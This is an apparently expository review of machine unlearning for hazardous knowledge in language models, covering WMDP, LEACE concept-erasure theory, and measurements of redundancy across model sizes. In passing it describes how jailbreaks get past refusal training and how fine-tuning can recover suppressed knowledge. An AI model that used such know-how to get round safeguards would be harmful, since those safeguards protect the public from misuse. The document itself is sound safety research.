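# Redundant representations in larger language models and the removal of dangerous knowledge

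## What removing knowledge from a model means, and why redundancy might defeat it

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it no longer has, or no longer shows, some chosen knowledge. It began as a way to honour privacy requests. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots, now also apply it to hazardous knowledge, meaning facts and skills that would give someone real help in causing serious harm, such as making a biological weapon or attacking a power grid's computers. Many methods change only a single direction in the model's internal activity or a small part of its weights. But a model may hold the same information in more than one place, which researchers call redundancy. If larger models hold more copies, such a small edit may miss more of them.

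### How a language model holds information

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Each token enters as a vector, a list of d numbers, where d runs to several thousand in a typical model. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, often dozens of them. Every layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a bank of simple units called neurons, works on each token's vector separately. Neither part replaces the vector. Each computes something from it and adds the result back, so that after layer l

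h(l) = h(l−1) + attention output + MLP output.

Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. Its final value determines the probability the model assigns to each possible next token. Because the stream is a sum, two layers far apart can add the same information to it, and deleting one contribution leaves the other in place.

A direction is a unit vector r in this d-dimensional space. The dot product r·h measures how far the stream extends along r, and for some concepts that one number tracks whether the concept is present. An edit can delete it:

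h′ = h − (r·h)r.

Deleting r is a projection onto the space at right angles to r. An edit's rank is the number of independent directions in which it makes a difference, so this is a rank-one edit. With d = 4,096, it leaves the other 4,095 dimensions unchanged. The same kind of edit can be made to weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Adding a matrix of the form uvᵀ to a weight matrix changes its response only to the part of the input along v, and shifts the output only along u. A low-rank edit is one confined to a few directions.

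Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. It may change every weight or only some. A model has open weights when its developer publishes the weights for anyone to download, run, fine-tune or edit.

### Why developers want removal and not only refusal

The usual safeguard is to train a model to refuse harmful requests. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, object that attackers can get past a refusal with adversarial prompts, known as jailbreaks, and that the model still has the dangerous knowledge. If a developer had removed that knowledge, a successful jailbreak could not extract it. According to the second update of the International AI Safety Report (2025), three leading companies added safeguards to new models because their own tests could not rule out that the models could help with biological weapons.

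The case for removing dangerous knowledge is stronger when a model's weights are open. The provider of a closed model can filter inputs and outputs and watch for abuse. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) stresses that once the weights are public, anyone downstream can modify the model in any way they like, and nobody can recall the copies. Any remaining protection therefore has to be in the weights.

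Much dangerous knowledge is dual-use, so removing it also makes the model less useful for legitimate work, such as defending against computer intrusion. Li and colleagues suggest serving the reduced model to the public and the full one to vetted researchers, which works only while the developer keeps the weights private. Small edits are appealing partly because they are meant to limit the loss of usefulness by leaving the rest of the model alone.

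### WMDP and its limits

A public test that asked for weapon recipes would spread them, so Li and colleagues built the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP) from multiple-choice questions about precursors, neighbours or components of hazardous knowledge. Research on making pathogens more transmissible is a precursor to developing new viruses. A cyberweapon needs a payload, a trigger and a means of infection, so a question about payloads tests a component. Academics and consultants wrote the questions from models of how an attacker would proceed, at least two experts from different organisations checked each one, and the team removed sensitive material. The published version of *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) has 3,668 questions. *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026) gives the split as about 1,270 on biology, 1,990 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. Each question has four options,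 so blind guessing scores 25%.

There is some evidence that the public questions are a reasonable proxy for dangerous knowledge. Li and colleagues withheld 122 biology questions they considered too sensitive to publish. The two models they tested scored about as well on these as on the public questions, both before and after unlearning.

A model with a high score is not necessarily dangerous, because it may be unable to combine the facts it knows. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) notes that the benchmark does not test whether a model gives hazardous help in conversation or can use its knowledge to complete a task of several steps. Li and colleagues take a low score as a sign that a model probably lacks the knowledge, which is reasonable for an unedited model. After an edit, however, a low score may only mean that the model no longer picks the correct multiple-choice answer.

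Some of the answers are also guessable. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest option scores 46% on the biology questions. They therefore made a stricter set of 868 questions by dropping those that three other models could answer from the options alone, and a second set of 1,076 in which the model scores each answer without seeing the others. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) reports a similar pattern in the cybersecurity part. The correct answer was the longest option in 52% of the 21 questions on which an attack raised the model's accuracy, compared with 14% of seven other questions. A sample of 28 questions is too small to be reliable, but it suggests that some apparent recovery of knowledge is a recovered ability to guess.

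### Behaviours, concepts and facts

An edit to a model can target a behaviour, a concept or a body of facts, and success with one is weak evidence about the others. Refusal is a behaviour, and because the model either answers or declines, a single internal signal could in principle control it. A concept is a property of a text, such as being about virology, and the usual test is whether a classifier trained on the model's activations can tell virology texts from the rest. A body of facts consists of thousands of associations among particular organisms, reagents and procedures, and a model can get any one of them right or wrong independently of the others. Deleting the signal that marks a text as virology could therefore leave all the model's facts about viruses in place.

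Facts also lack clear boundaries. Qiu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models*, distinguish requests to forget particular passages from requests to forget everything about an entity or a capability. For the broader kind, a developer usually has to assemble a forget set, which contains the data whose influence should be removed, and a retain set, on which the model should still perform well. What belongs in the forget set is open to dispute. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, ask whether a model that is to forget bomb-making should lose only step-by-step instructions or the relevant chemistry as well. They regard this as a policy question that cannot be settled with a dataset.

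### Suppression and removal

A model can stop giving an answer because the knowledge has been removed from its weights, or because it has been suppressed, meaning that it stays in the weights but no longer shows in ordinary outputs. Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, sort unlearning methods by which of these the designers intend. Gradient ascent, which runs training in reverse on the forget set so that its text becomes less probable, is meant to remove knowledge. Methods that push the internal vectors for hazardous text towards random ones are meant to suppress it. However, Ren and colleagues point to growing evidence that methods meant to remove knowledge may in effect only suppress it.

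Under the strictest definition of removal, which Yoon and colleagues adopt, a method unlearns a forget set F exactly if the models it produces follow the same probability distribution as models trained from scratch on the training data D without F. It unlearns F approximately if the distance between the two distributions stays within a stated tolerance. Yoon and colleagues would reserve the word "unlearning" for removal in this sense, and they class WMDP as a measure of suppressed capability.

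This definition is clear but suits hazardous knowledge badly. Retraining a frontier model is very expensive, and a developer who wants to remove a capability rarely has a complete list of the documents that taught it. Yoon and colleagues acknowledge that a retrained model may also still answer because the same fact appears elsewhere in the data. In *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) trace the difficulty to a false comparison with databases. An engineer can delete a document from a dataset before training but cannot find the corresponding entry in the trained weights, and what a model has generalised from many documents never had its own entry.

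*Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) uses information theory to explain how an edit can suppress knowledge without removing it. The decoder, the final stage of the model, turns the last hidden vector into token probabilities. By changing only the decoder, a developer can make the information about a sensitive answer in the outputs very small, but the information about it in the hidden vectors stays the same because it depends only on the earlier layers. This shows that suppression without removal is possible, but not that any particular edit works this way, since many edits change the earlier layers too. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) distinguishes more finely between a small output, a signal that a new readout could still recover, and a signal that has grown weaker inside the network. An edit may produce one of these without the others.

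Whether it matters that knowledge is suppressed rather than removed depends on who has the model's weights. Ren and colleagues think that suppression may be enough for filtering harmful knowledge, which is defensible if users can reach the model only through its provider's interface. Suppression is a poor safeguard for open-weight models, because attackers can fine-tune them freely. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) set a stricter ideal, in which the model remains unable to show the hazardous behaviour under extraction attacks, in unfamiliar settings such as foreign languages, and after small amounts of fine-tuning.

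### Four forms of redundancy

Redundancy means that more than one part of a model can supply the same information or function, so the model still has it after losing one of those parts. Redundancy takes at least four forms, and a small edit can miss each for a different reason.

Within a single layer, several neurons may respond to the same input and add the same information to the residual stream. Disabling one neuron leaves the others active. Whether projecting out one direction removes the information depends on the directions along which the neurons add it. If each of n neurons adds a multiple of the same vector r, their sum is also a multiple of r, and projecting out r removes it however large n is. If they add the information along k independent directions, and later layers can use any of them, the edit needs rank k.

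Copies may also sit in different layers. Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), a method for rewriting single facts, changes the weights of one MLP layer. It relies on causal tracing, which finds where in the network an intervention most affects the answer. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) points out that tracing identifies a fact's most salient location, not every location over which its influence spreads. When an edit disables an early layer, later layers also sometimes compensate for the loss, an effect known as self-repair.

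A model might also encode the same fact differently in different contexts. It might use one encoding for multiple-choice questions and another for open-ended prose or for French. A developer who computes a direction from multiple-choice questions would edit the encoding used for those questions and could leave the others intact. WMDP in its standard form would not detect the remaining knowledge, because it also uses multiple-choice questions.

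Knowledge that follows from other knowledge may be recoverable even when the model has no second copy of it. Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, argue that a model stripped of a particular chemical synthesis route may rebuild it by recombining benign chemistry that it has kept. Yoon and colleagues give a harmless example. If a developer removes the fact that Paris is the capital of France, but the model retains the facts that the Eiffel Tower stands in Paris and that it stands in the French capital, the deleted fact still follows. Searching for more copies would not help, because the developer would have to remove the premises, and for hazardous subjects many of the premises are ordinary science.

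### The argument in three premises

The case that redundancy defeats small edits can now be put as three premises.

1. Redundancy grows with model size.
2. A small edit reaches only some of the copies.
3. The copies it misses are enough to restore the capability.

If all three hold, small edits become less reliable as models get larger. As a toy example, suppose a model holds k copies of a fact and an edit has a 90% chance of removing each one, independently of the others. The chance of removing them all is 0.9 to the power k, which is 90% for one copy, 59% for five and 12% for twenty. If every copy instead lies along the same direction, the edit removes all of them or none, and the chance stays at 90% for any k.

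A rising number of copies is therefore not enough to support the argument. The copies must lie in different directions or places, and the edit must stay small as they multiply, although a developer can enlarge the edit along with the model. The premises must also concern the same form of redundancy. Finding many duplicate neurons in large models would not support the argument if the model regains the capability by inference from benign chemistry.

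Testing the first premise requires models of one family, trained on the same data at different sizes. A suitable measure would be the number of neurons or directions that a researcher must disable before the model loses a given fact. The researcher has to use the same fact at every size, because larger models also know more. The result is hard to predict, since extra capacity could hold spare copies of the same facts or hold more facts.

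Evidence on the second premise comes from theorems and experiments. The theorems establish limits on what erasing a few directions can guarantee. In experiments, researchers can edit a model and then look for what the edit missed by training classifiers on the hidden vectors, disabling more components to see what changes (ablation), or asking the same question in another format or language.

The third premise is the most demanding, because a classifier may detect traces of knowledge that the model cannot use. The most direct test is to fine-tune the edited model on some of the removed facts and ask about the others. If it recalls facts that were not in the fine-tuning data and that it could not have inferred from those that were, it must have stored them all along. More frequent answers should count as recovery only if they are correct, just as *Hidden not Deleted* requires a recovered detector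 to distinguish inputs that contain a feature from inputs that do not. The test also needs a comparison with a model that never had the knowledge, such as those that O'Brien and colleagues trained on data filtered to remove the relevant biology.

Researchers can also test the conclusion directly by applying the same edit to models of several sizes. If the edit works less well on larger models, that would fit the argument but not confirm it, because larger models may learn faster from a few examples. That alone could bring a capability back quickly, even if no copy had survived.

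## What theory says a small edit can and cannot remove

Concept erasure transforms activations so that a chosen class of classifiers can no longer detect a concept in them. For linear classifiers, which score an activation vector by taking weighted sums of its coordinates, Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) proved in *LEACE* exactly which edits succeed and how many directions they must remove. The theorem does not cover the nonlinear ways in which a neural network also uses its own activations.

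### When a linear classifier can learn nothing

Let X be the activation vector of a randomly chosen text and Z its label, one of k classes. With k = 2, for example, the classes might be texts about virology and all other texts. A linear classifier computes scores Ax + b from an activation vector x, using a fixed matrix A and vector b. A constant predictor outputs the same scores for every x, so at best it reflects how common each class is. X linearly guards Z if, for every loss function that is convex in the scores, no linear classifier has a lower expected loss than the best constant predictor. These loss functions include cross-entropy, the usual training loss for classifiers.

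Belrose and colleagues prove that these conditions are equivalent:

1. X linearly guards Z.
2. Every class has the same mean activation vector: E[X | Z = j] = E[X] for each class j.
3. The cross-covariance matrix Σ_XZ, which holds the covariance of each activation coordinate with each class label, is zero.

The step from equal means to guardedness is short. Because the loss is convex, a classifier's average loss on a class is at least the loss at its average score for that class. Because the classifier is linear, that average score is simply its score at the class mean. If all classes share one mean, they share one such score, and a constant predictor could output it. Conversely, if the means differ, one can start from the best constant predictor, tilt the weights slightly along the difference, and lower the cross-entropy. The link to covariance is an identity:

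Cov(X_i, Z_j) = P(Z = j) · (E[X_i | Z = j] − E[X_i]).

Since every class has positive probability, the left side is zero for all i and j exactly when the means agree.

The guarantee covers expected loss, not accuracy. Suppose one coordinate is +1 for 90% of virology texts and −9 for the rest, with the signs reversed for other texts. Both classes then have a mean of zero, so a classifier trained with cross-entropy gains nothing from the coordinate. But a threshold at zero labels 90% of the texts correctly, and a neuron can apply such a threshold.

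### The LEACE formula

Equalising the means is easy for anyone willing to wreck the activations, since setting every vector to zero would do it. LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) is the transformation that equalises them with the smallest mean squared change, among all those that multiply by a matrix and add a constant:

r(x) = x − W⁺ P W (x − E[X]).

W is the whitening matrix, the inverse square root of the activations' covariance matrix, and W⁺ undoes it. (If some directions have no variance, a pseudoinverse replaces the inverse.) P is the orthogonal projection onto the column space of WΣ_XZ. From right to left, the formula subtracts the mean and then whitens the result, which makes the coordinates uncorrelated with equal variance. P keeps only the part of the whitened vector along directions that covary with the label. W⁺ returns that part to the original scale, and LEACE subtracts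 it from x.

A small example shows why whitening helps. Let z be +1 or −1, let n be independent noise, and let the two coordinates be z + n and n. The class means differ only in the first coordinate. An ordinary orthogonal projection sets that coordinate to zero and gives (0, n). LEACE uses the correlation between the coordinates and gives (n, n), which removes z but keeps n in the first coordinate.

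*MidSteer* (Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues, 2026) proves that the familiar edit h′ = h − (r·h)r coincides with LEACE when r points along the difference between two class means and the activations already have zero mean and identity covariance. Real activations rarely have both properties. Without them, projecting out the mean difference still makes the two means equal, but it changes the activations more than necessary. If r is some other vector, such as the weights of a trained classifier, the means generally still differ after the edit.

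### How many directions an edit must remove

Multiplying the activations by a matrix M guards the label exactly when MΣ_XZ = 0. M must therefore delete the whole column space of Σ_XZ, whose dimension is the rank of Σ_XZ. Column j equals P(Z = j) times the difference between the mean of class j and the overall mean. Because the overall mean is the weighted average of the class means, the k columns sum to zero, so at most k − 1 of them are independent. For a concept with two classes, M needs to delete only one direction. The bound does not depend on the model's width or on how many neurons carry the concept.

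Earlier methods removed far more. Researchers first projected out hand-picked directions, such as the difference between the word vectors for "he" and "she". In *Null It Out*, Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) replaced these with iterative nullspace projection (INLP). INLP trains a linear classifier for the concept, removes the directions the classifier uses by projecting the data onto its nullspace, and repeats with a new classifier until none succeeds. On word vectors, a linear classifier could initially distinguish male-associated from female-associated words with 100% accuracy. Accuracy fell to 54.4% after ten rounds of INLP and 49.3% after 35, whereas removing ten hand-picked directions left it at 80.7%. Ravfogel and colleagues concluded that gender occupies dozens to hundreds of directions.

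The theorem implies that two directions would have been enough to guard the experiment's three classes (male, female and neutral). INLP needs many rounds because each round removes a classifier's weight vector, which usually points in a different direction from the difference between class means, so part of that difference survives. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues, 2022) got linear protection comparable to 35 rounds of INLP from a single projection along the mean difference. When Belrose and colleagues erased 18 part-of-speech tags from BERT, an early language model, LEACE removed 17 dimensions. INLP removed 360, and a classifier could still predict the tags better than chance.

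Deleting extra directions is itself harmful to a model. *Amnesic Probing* (2020), by Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, used INLP to remove the grammatical role of each word, a label with 41 classes, from BERT. Word-prediction accuracy fell from 57% to under 5%, but deleting the same number of random directions did exactly as much damage. The number of INLP rounds is therefore a poor measure of how widely a model has spread a concept.

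The bound of k − 1 guarantees a small edit for a single coarse concept but allows a large one for a body of facts. Removing one direction can hide whether a text is about virology. Hiding which of a thousand organisms it discusses may require removing 999, and hiding a label with more than 4,096 classes could require removing every direction in a 4,096-dimensional activation space.

### Illustration (a): two neurons with the same bit

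Let z be a bit, +1 or −1 with equal chance, and let two neurons have activations z + n₁ and z + n₂, where n₁ and n₂ are independent normal noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The sign of their average gives the bit with 92% accuracy. Ablating one neuron lowers this to 84%, so the bit can still be read from the other with a modest loss of accuracy.

The class means are (1, 1) and (−1, −1), which differ along r = (1, 1)/√2. Projecting out r leaves (n₁ − n₂)/2 on the first neuron and the negative of that on the second. Neither contains z, so no classifier, linear or nonlinear, can do better than guessing.

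This qualifies the rule that removing information along k independent directions requires an edit of rank k. Each neuron here is a separate direction, but a rank-one edit is enough because the copies always appear together in the same proportions.

Deleting parts can therefore make a concept look harder to remove than it is. Zhang, Bietti and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model*, examined a transformer with about 300 million parameters that estimates galaxies' redshifts, a proxy for their distance. They trained linear probes, simple models that predict a property from activations, to recover how spread out a galaxy's light is. A probe on all twelve attention heads of the first layer explained 89% of the variance, and a probe retrained without the most informative head still explained 77%. This result alone does not show whether the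 heads share a direction.

### Illustration (b): a bit that depends on two features

Let x₁ and x₂ each be +1 or −1, independently and with equal probability, and let the bit be the sign of x₁x₂. The bit is positive at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and negative at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both classes have mean (0, 0), so the cross-covariance between the vector and the bit is zero, and LEACE returns every vector unchanged.

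The bit can still be read exactly, because |x₁ + x₂| is 2 when the bit is positive and 0 when it is negative. Two ordinary neurons can compute this absolute value, one passing on the positive part of x₁ + x₂ and the other the positive part of −(x₁ + x₂). The model's next MLP could do this in one step.

A rank-one edit can remove the bit, because projecting out x₁ leaves only x₂, which carries no information about the bit on its own. But the edit also destroys x₁, and comparing class means doesn't reveal that x₁ is the direction to remove. The obstacle in this example is therefore the method of finding the direction, not the number of directions. Redundancy isn't the obstacle either, because the model holds the bit only once.

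Ravfogel and colleagues found something similar with the word vectors. After INLP had reduced the linear classifier to guessing, a small neural network trained on the same vectors recovered gender with 85.0% accuracy. A different nonlinear classifier, a support vector machine with a radial kernel, performed only at chance. Whether a concept still appears to be present therefore depends on which classifier is used to test for it.

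Linearly erasing a concept from a language model's last hidden vector does not guarantee that the model's choice of token reveals nothing about the concept. Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022), in *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*, consider four clusters of points, one in each quadrant of the plane, which a linear eraser would leave unchanged. A classifier with four outputs can identify the quadrant, which reveals the concept, because choosing the highest of several linear scores is not a linear operation. They prove a general version of this, and also that a classifier with two outputs cannot leak the concept under certain assumptions. A language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens, so the two-output result does not cover it.

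Belrose and colleagues found a milder form of leakage after erasing gender from BERT's representations of short biographies. The average gap between men and women in how often a classifier correctly identified their profession fell from 0.198 to 0.084. When they retrained the classifier on the erased representations, the gap rose to 0.158. Gender could no longer be read across the biographies as a whole, but the classifier could apparently still use differences between men and women within each profession.

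### Illustration (c): a different direction in each context

Suppose a model meets a concept in m equally common contexts, such as multiple-choice questions, prose and French. In context c it stores the bit z along its own unit direction e_c, and the m directions are at right angles to one another. Pooled over contexts, the class means differ along

u = (e₁ + … + e_m)/√m.

Projecting out u makes the pooled means equal, so the edited activations pass the linear test exactly. In context c, however, the bit now lies along e_c − u/√m, whose squared length is 1 − 1/m, so half the squared signal remains for m = 2 and nine tenths for m = 10. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 in every direction, a classifier given the context is right 97.7% of the time before the edit. After the edit, it is right 92.1% of the time for m = 2 and 97.1% for m = 10.

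The pooled classifier fails because the remnants cancel. With m = 2, the bit survives along e₁ − e₂ with opposite signs in the two contexts. A network can easily distinguish a multiple-choice question from an essay, so its later layers could use the context to restore the sign.

Choosing a better direction does not help much. An orthogonal projection of rank r removes at most r/m of the squared signal on average over contexts, because the squared lengths of the removed parts of e₁, …, e_m cannot add up to more than r. Removing the whole signal takes m directions, and the developer must know what the contexts are.

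When Ravfogel and colleagues introduced INLP, they noted that pooled and separate tests can give different results. A dataset of biographies can be guarded for gender as a whole while gender remains predictable among, for example, nurses. To address this, they trained each round's classifier on people from a single randomly chosen profession. A developer could do the same with languages or question formats, but only with those the developer thinks of.

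The evidence on whether language models store the concept of truthfulness in this way is mixed. Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, trained linear probes to tell from a model's activations whether its answer was correct. They used seven question sets and three models, the largest with about 8 billion parameters. Most pairs of probes had a cosine similarity below 0.5 and transferred poorly from one task to another. The probes for two sets of general-knowledge questions were an exception, with a similarity above 0.7. Combining the probes from six tasks did not match the performance of the probe trained on the seventh.

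"Orthogonal" overstates these results, because a cosine of 0.5 is an angle of 60 degrees. A probe's weights also depend on the noise in each dataset, so two probes can differ more than the underlying mean differences do. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the same activations contain some directions that carry truthfulness across all the subjects tested, and others that work for only one subject and remain after the shared directions are removed. A real concept may well fall between illustrations (a) and (c), with a shared part that a small edit removes and specific parts that it leaves in place.

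### Guarding against nonlinear readers

The natural response to illustration (b) is to erase nonlinear traces as well. Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues (2022), in *Kernelized Concept Erasure*, trained an eraser against classifiers that first pass the data through a kernel, a fixed nonlinear transformation. The eraser stopped the classifiers it was trained against, but not other nonlinear classifiers. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that no practical method can block every nonlinear classifier without ruining the activations, unless one knows in detail how the data was generated. In the worst case, a network could store the concept in effectively encrypted form.

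Later methods do better against the probes their designers test, but they have drawbacks. In *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025), probes fall to near-random accuracy in some settings, but the concept becomes harder to recover only as the method keeps fewer dimensions, the opposite of a low-rank edit, which changes only a few. Obliviator, another nonlinear eraser, can return vectors with a different number of dimensions from the originals, and *MANCE* (2026) points out that these cannot simply be put back into the model. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) gives a cleaner solution in a toy example, mapping the members of one group exactly onto those of the other so that no probe of any kind can tell them apart. It is meant for cases where the developer already knows which concept to erase.

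A large edit damages useful concepts when the unwanted concept overlaps with them. Pont and Garth (2026), in *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations*, measure this overlap by erasing one concept and recording how much harder another becomes to predict. Separating the unwanted concept from the task before erasing it raised accuracy on the worst-served group by an average of 21.89 points, while about as much of the unwanted concept remained readable. Biology used in both medicine and weapons is presumably hard to separate this way.

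### Whether later layers can recompute an erased concept

If an edit at one layer removed every trace of some property of the text from every token's vector, no later layer could recover the property, because later layers compute only from those vectors. Linear guardedness does not rule out such recovery. The next MLP may turn a nonlinear trace into a linear one, as in illustration (b), and attention may copy the information from tokens that the edit did not cover.

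Elazar and colleagues tested this in BERT by removing each word's part of speech at one layer and training probes on the layers after it. When the word was visible, removal at any of the first seven layers lowered the later probes' accuracy by only 6 to 13 points, while removal in the second half of the network lowered it by 17 to 46. When they masked the word, leaving only its neighbours to infer from, early removal had a lasting effect. After removal at the second layer, later probes scored between 32.7% and 42.1%, not far above the 31.8% from always guessing the most common tag. A plausible explanation is that later layers have a second way to get a word's part of speech only when the word is visible.

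The astronomy model rebuilt its erased concept within one layer. Zhang and colleagues applied a rank-one LEACE edit after the first layer, which cut the share of variance in the galaxies' spread that a linear probe could explain from 90% to zero. After the next layer's attention step, the share was back at 91%, the same as in the unedited model. The researchers had fitted the eraser to the average over all token positions, so differences between positions may have supplied the missing information. However, the rebuilt version did not fully replace the original. The edit reduced the variance explained by a redshift probe in the final layer by 0.054, five times the loss from a control edit.

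The obvious countermeasure is to edit every layer, which Belrose and colleagues call concept scrubbing and have applied to language models of several sizes. Each edit changes what later layers receive, so they fit the erasers in order, computing each one from activations that the earlier ones have changed. The total edit remains fairly small, at k − 1 directions per layer. Belrose and colleagues leave open whether a model trained under such a constraint would learn to store the concept nonlinearly instead.

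The theorem is also hard to apply to facts, because it covers properties that vary from text to text, while a fact such as which reagent a procedure requires is stored in the model's weights. Even if an edit deletes the answer from the activations at layer 10, those activations still encode the question, and an MLP at layer 20 that has stored the association can supply the answer.

A direction that reveals stored knowledge may also contribute little to producing it. In *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, Rupa and Andy (2026) trained a probe to distinguish passages that a 70-million-parameter model had memorised from paraphrases it had not. Projecting out the probe's direction at one layer cut the probe's advantage over a control at that layer from 0.643 to 0.161. The model still recited the passages, and the log-probability of their text fell by at most 0.116 per token. Rupa and Andy add that LEACE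 assumes a fixed concept that the developer can specify in advance, and that memorisation is not such a concept.

Their experiments also show how a probe can mislead an auditor. When they trained a model to suppress the direction, the probe's accuracy fell below chance at all four model sizes they tested. This is not evidence of thorough erasure, because anyone can recover the information by reversing the answers of a probe that is nearly always wrong. Low accuracy also doesn't prove that a model has stopped using a concept. In the astronomy model, a linear probe could explain only 26% of the variance in galaxies' dust from the output of one attention head, but deleting that head harmed the model's redshift estimates, especially for dusty galaxies, far more than deleting any other head in its layer.

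### Which forms of redundancy threaten a low-rank edit

Duplicate neurons are the least serious problem for the developer. As long as they contribute to the same activation vector in fixed proportions, one projection removes them all, however many a larger model has. They defeat only edits that delete neurons one at a time. Copies in different layers are more serious, but a developer can remove them with one small edit per layer, provided each edit targets the right direction and the later weights do not supply the knowledge in some other form.

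The main threat to a low-rank edit is that a model may encode the same knowledge along different directions in different contexts. The rank needed to remove it then grows with the number of contexts, and a test that pools the contexts shows success while most of the signal remains. A linear edit can also fail to remove a single copy of the knowledge if it is encoded nonlinearly, so a failed edit is not by itself evidence of redundancy. The theorem does not cover knowledge that a model can infer from benign facts, because there is no stored direction to erase.

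Growing redundancy is a reason to doubt that small edits can remove knowledge only if larger models use a larger number of separate directions for the same knowledge in different contexts, or if more of their layers supply it independently.

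## Measurements of redundancy, and whether it grows with model size

Apparently nobody has yet counted how many directions or layers hold the same fact in models of different sizes. Researchers have instead measured how much of a network they can delete before its performance drops, how similar its layers are, and the extent to which later layers compensate for a deletion. This evidence is indirect, because a network also survives a deletion when the deleted part held nothing relevant. Some of the clearest results come from image classifiers, not language models.

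### Random subsets of a wide layer

Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2023), in *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations*, took the last hidden layer of a pretrained image classifier, kept a random subset of its neurons, and trained a linear classifier on that subset for a new task. They define diffused redundancy as

DR = 1 − f/n,

where n is the number of neurons in the layer and f is the smallest number of randomly chosen neurons that, on average, reach a fraction δ of the full layer's accuracy. If δ is 0.9 and DR is 0.95, a random twentieth of the neurons achieves 90% of the full accuracy. Multiplying 1 − DR by n gives the number of neurons needed. The table does this for two tasks, CIFAR-10 (ten classes of everyday objects) and Flowers (102 kinds of flower).

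| Network | Neurons in layer | Needed for CIFAR-10 | Needed for Flowers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT S-16 | 384 | 115 | 192 |
| ViT S-32 | 384 | 115 | 192 |
| ResNet18 | 512 | 102 | 256 |
| ResNet50 | 2,048 | 205 | 1,638 |
| WideResNet50-2 | 2,048 | 102 | 1,024 |
| VGG16 | 4,096 | 205 | 819 |

On the ten-class task, a layer of 4,096 neurons needs less than twice as many of its neurons as a layer of 384 does, so most of the additional neurons are unnecessary. The flower task needs more neurons in every network, and the number varies widely. Hazardous knowledge, like flower classification, involves many fine distinctions, so results from coarse tasks probably overstate how redundantly a network stores it. Average accuracy also doesn't show differences between classes. When Nanda and colleagues dropped neurons, most of the loss in accuracy was in a few classes.

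These networks differ in more than width, so Nanda and colleagues pretrained versions of ResNet50 with narrower final layers. Redundancy decreased as the layer narrowed, and a version with eight final neurons needed nearly all of them.

In *Redundant representations help generalization in wide neural networks* (2021), Doimo, Glielmo and colleagues kept a random chunk of neurons in the final hidden layer of wide image classifiers and set the rest to zero, without retraining. Above a critical size, a chunk made about as many errors as a complete network only as wide as the chunk. The critical size was about 50 of 512 neurons for telling odd from even handwritten digits, 100 of 512 for CIFAR-10 and 200 of 1,024 for CIFAR-100. The layers therefore held roughly ten, five and five interchangeable chunks, which Doimo and colleagues call clones.

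Once a layer is wide enough, the number of clones grows in proportion to its width. A linear map could reconstruct almost the whole layer from a single clone, and the remaining error looked like independent noise. For chunks of w neurons, the gap between their error and its limit shrank in proportion to 1/√w, just as the error of an average falls with repeated measurements. *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025), a thesis that covers the same experiments, likewise describes a wide network as implicitly averaging over its clones.

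Clones formed only when training included weight decay, a penalty on large weights, and continued until the network made no errors on its training data. The largest ResNet50 that Doimo and colleagues trained on ImageNet, a much harder set of photographs, still misclassified about 8% of its training images. It had no clones, even with 8,192 neurons in its final layer. Language models are probably closer to this case, since text is never predictable enough for a model to reach zero loss. A fact that recurs thousands of times in the training data might be an exception, because a model can learn it perfectly.

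Nanda and colleagues found redundancy in ImageNet-trained networks, but they retrained the classifier, tested on other tasks and accepted 90% of the full accuracy. How redundant a layer appears therefore depends on the task and on how much accuracy one is willing to lose.

Both experiments support the claim that wider layers contain more duplicate neurons, but neither is evidence that these duplicates would defeat a low-rank edit. When k was more than about a fifth of the layer's neurons, k random neurons in ResNet50 did about as well as the k directions along which the activations vary most. Doimo and colleagues estimated that the final activations vary in only 2 dimensions for the digits, 12 for CIFAR-10 and 14 for CIFAR-100. So the neurons appear to be many different mixtures of a few shared features, which a few projections would remove.

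### Deleting layers from models of different sizes

Language models tolerate the loss of whole layers well. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that deleting any single layer except the first barely worsened a model's predictions. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2024), Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark deleted layers or swapped neighbouring ones in eight models. The models kept 72–95% of their prediction accuracy without retraining, and those with more layers were more robust.

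Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, removed the block of layers whose output differed least in direction from its input, then repaired the join with a little fine-tuning on ordinary web text. As they removed larger blocks, accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark of general knowledge, stayed nearly flat and then fell abruptly to chance. The fall came after they had removed about 20% of the layers in the Qwen family, 25% in Phi-2, 35% in Mistral-7B and 45–55% in Llama-2, whose models range from 7 to 70 billion parameters.

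Gromov and colleagues found that larger and deeper models were more robust to layer removal overall. Within the Llama-2 family, however, a tenfold increase in parameters changed the removable share of layers by at most about ten percentage points, much less than the difference between families. The number of removable layers still grows with model size, because larger models have more layers.

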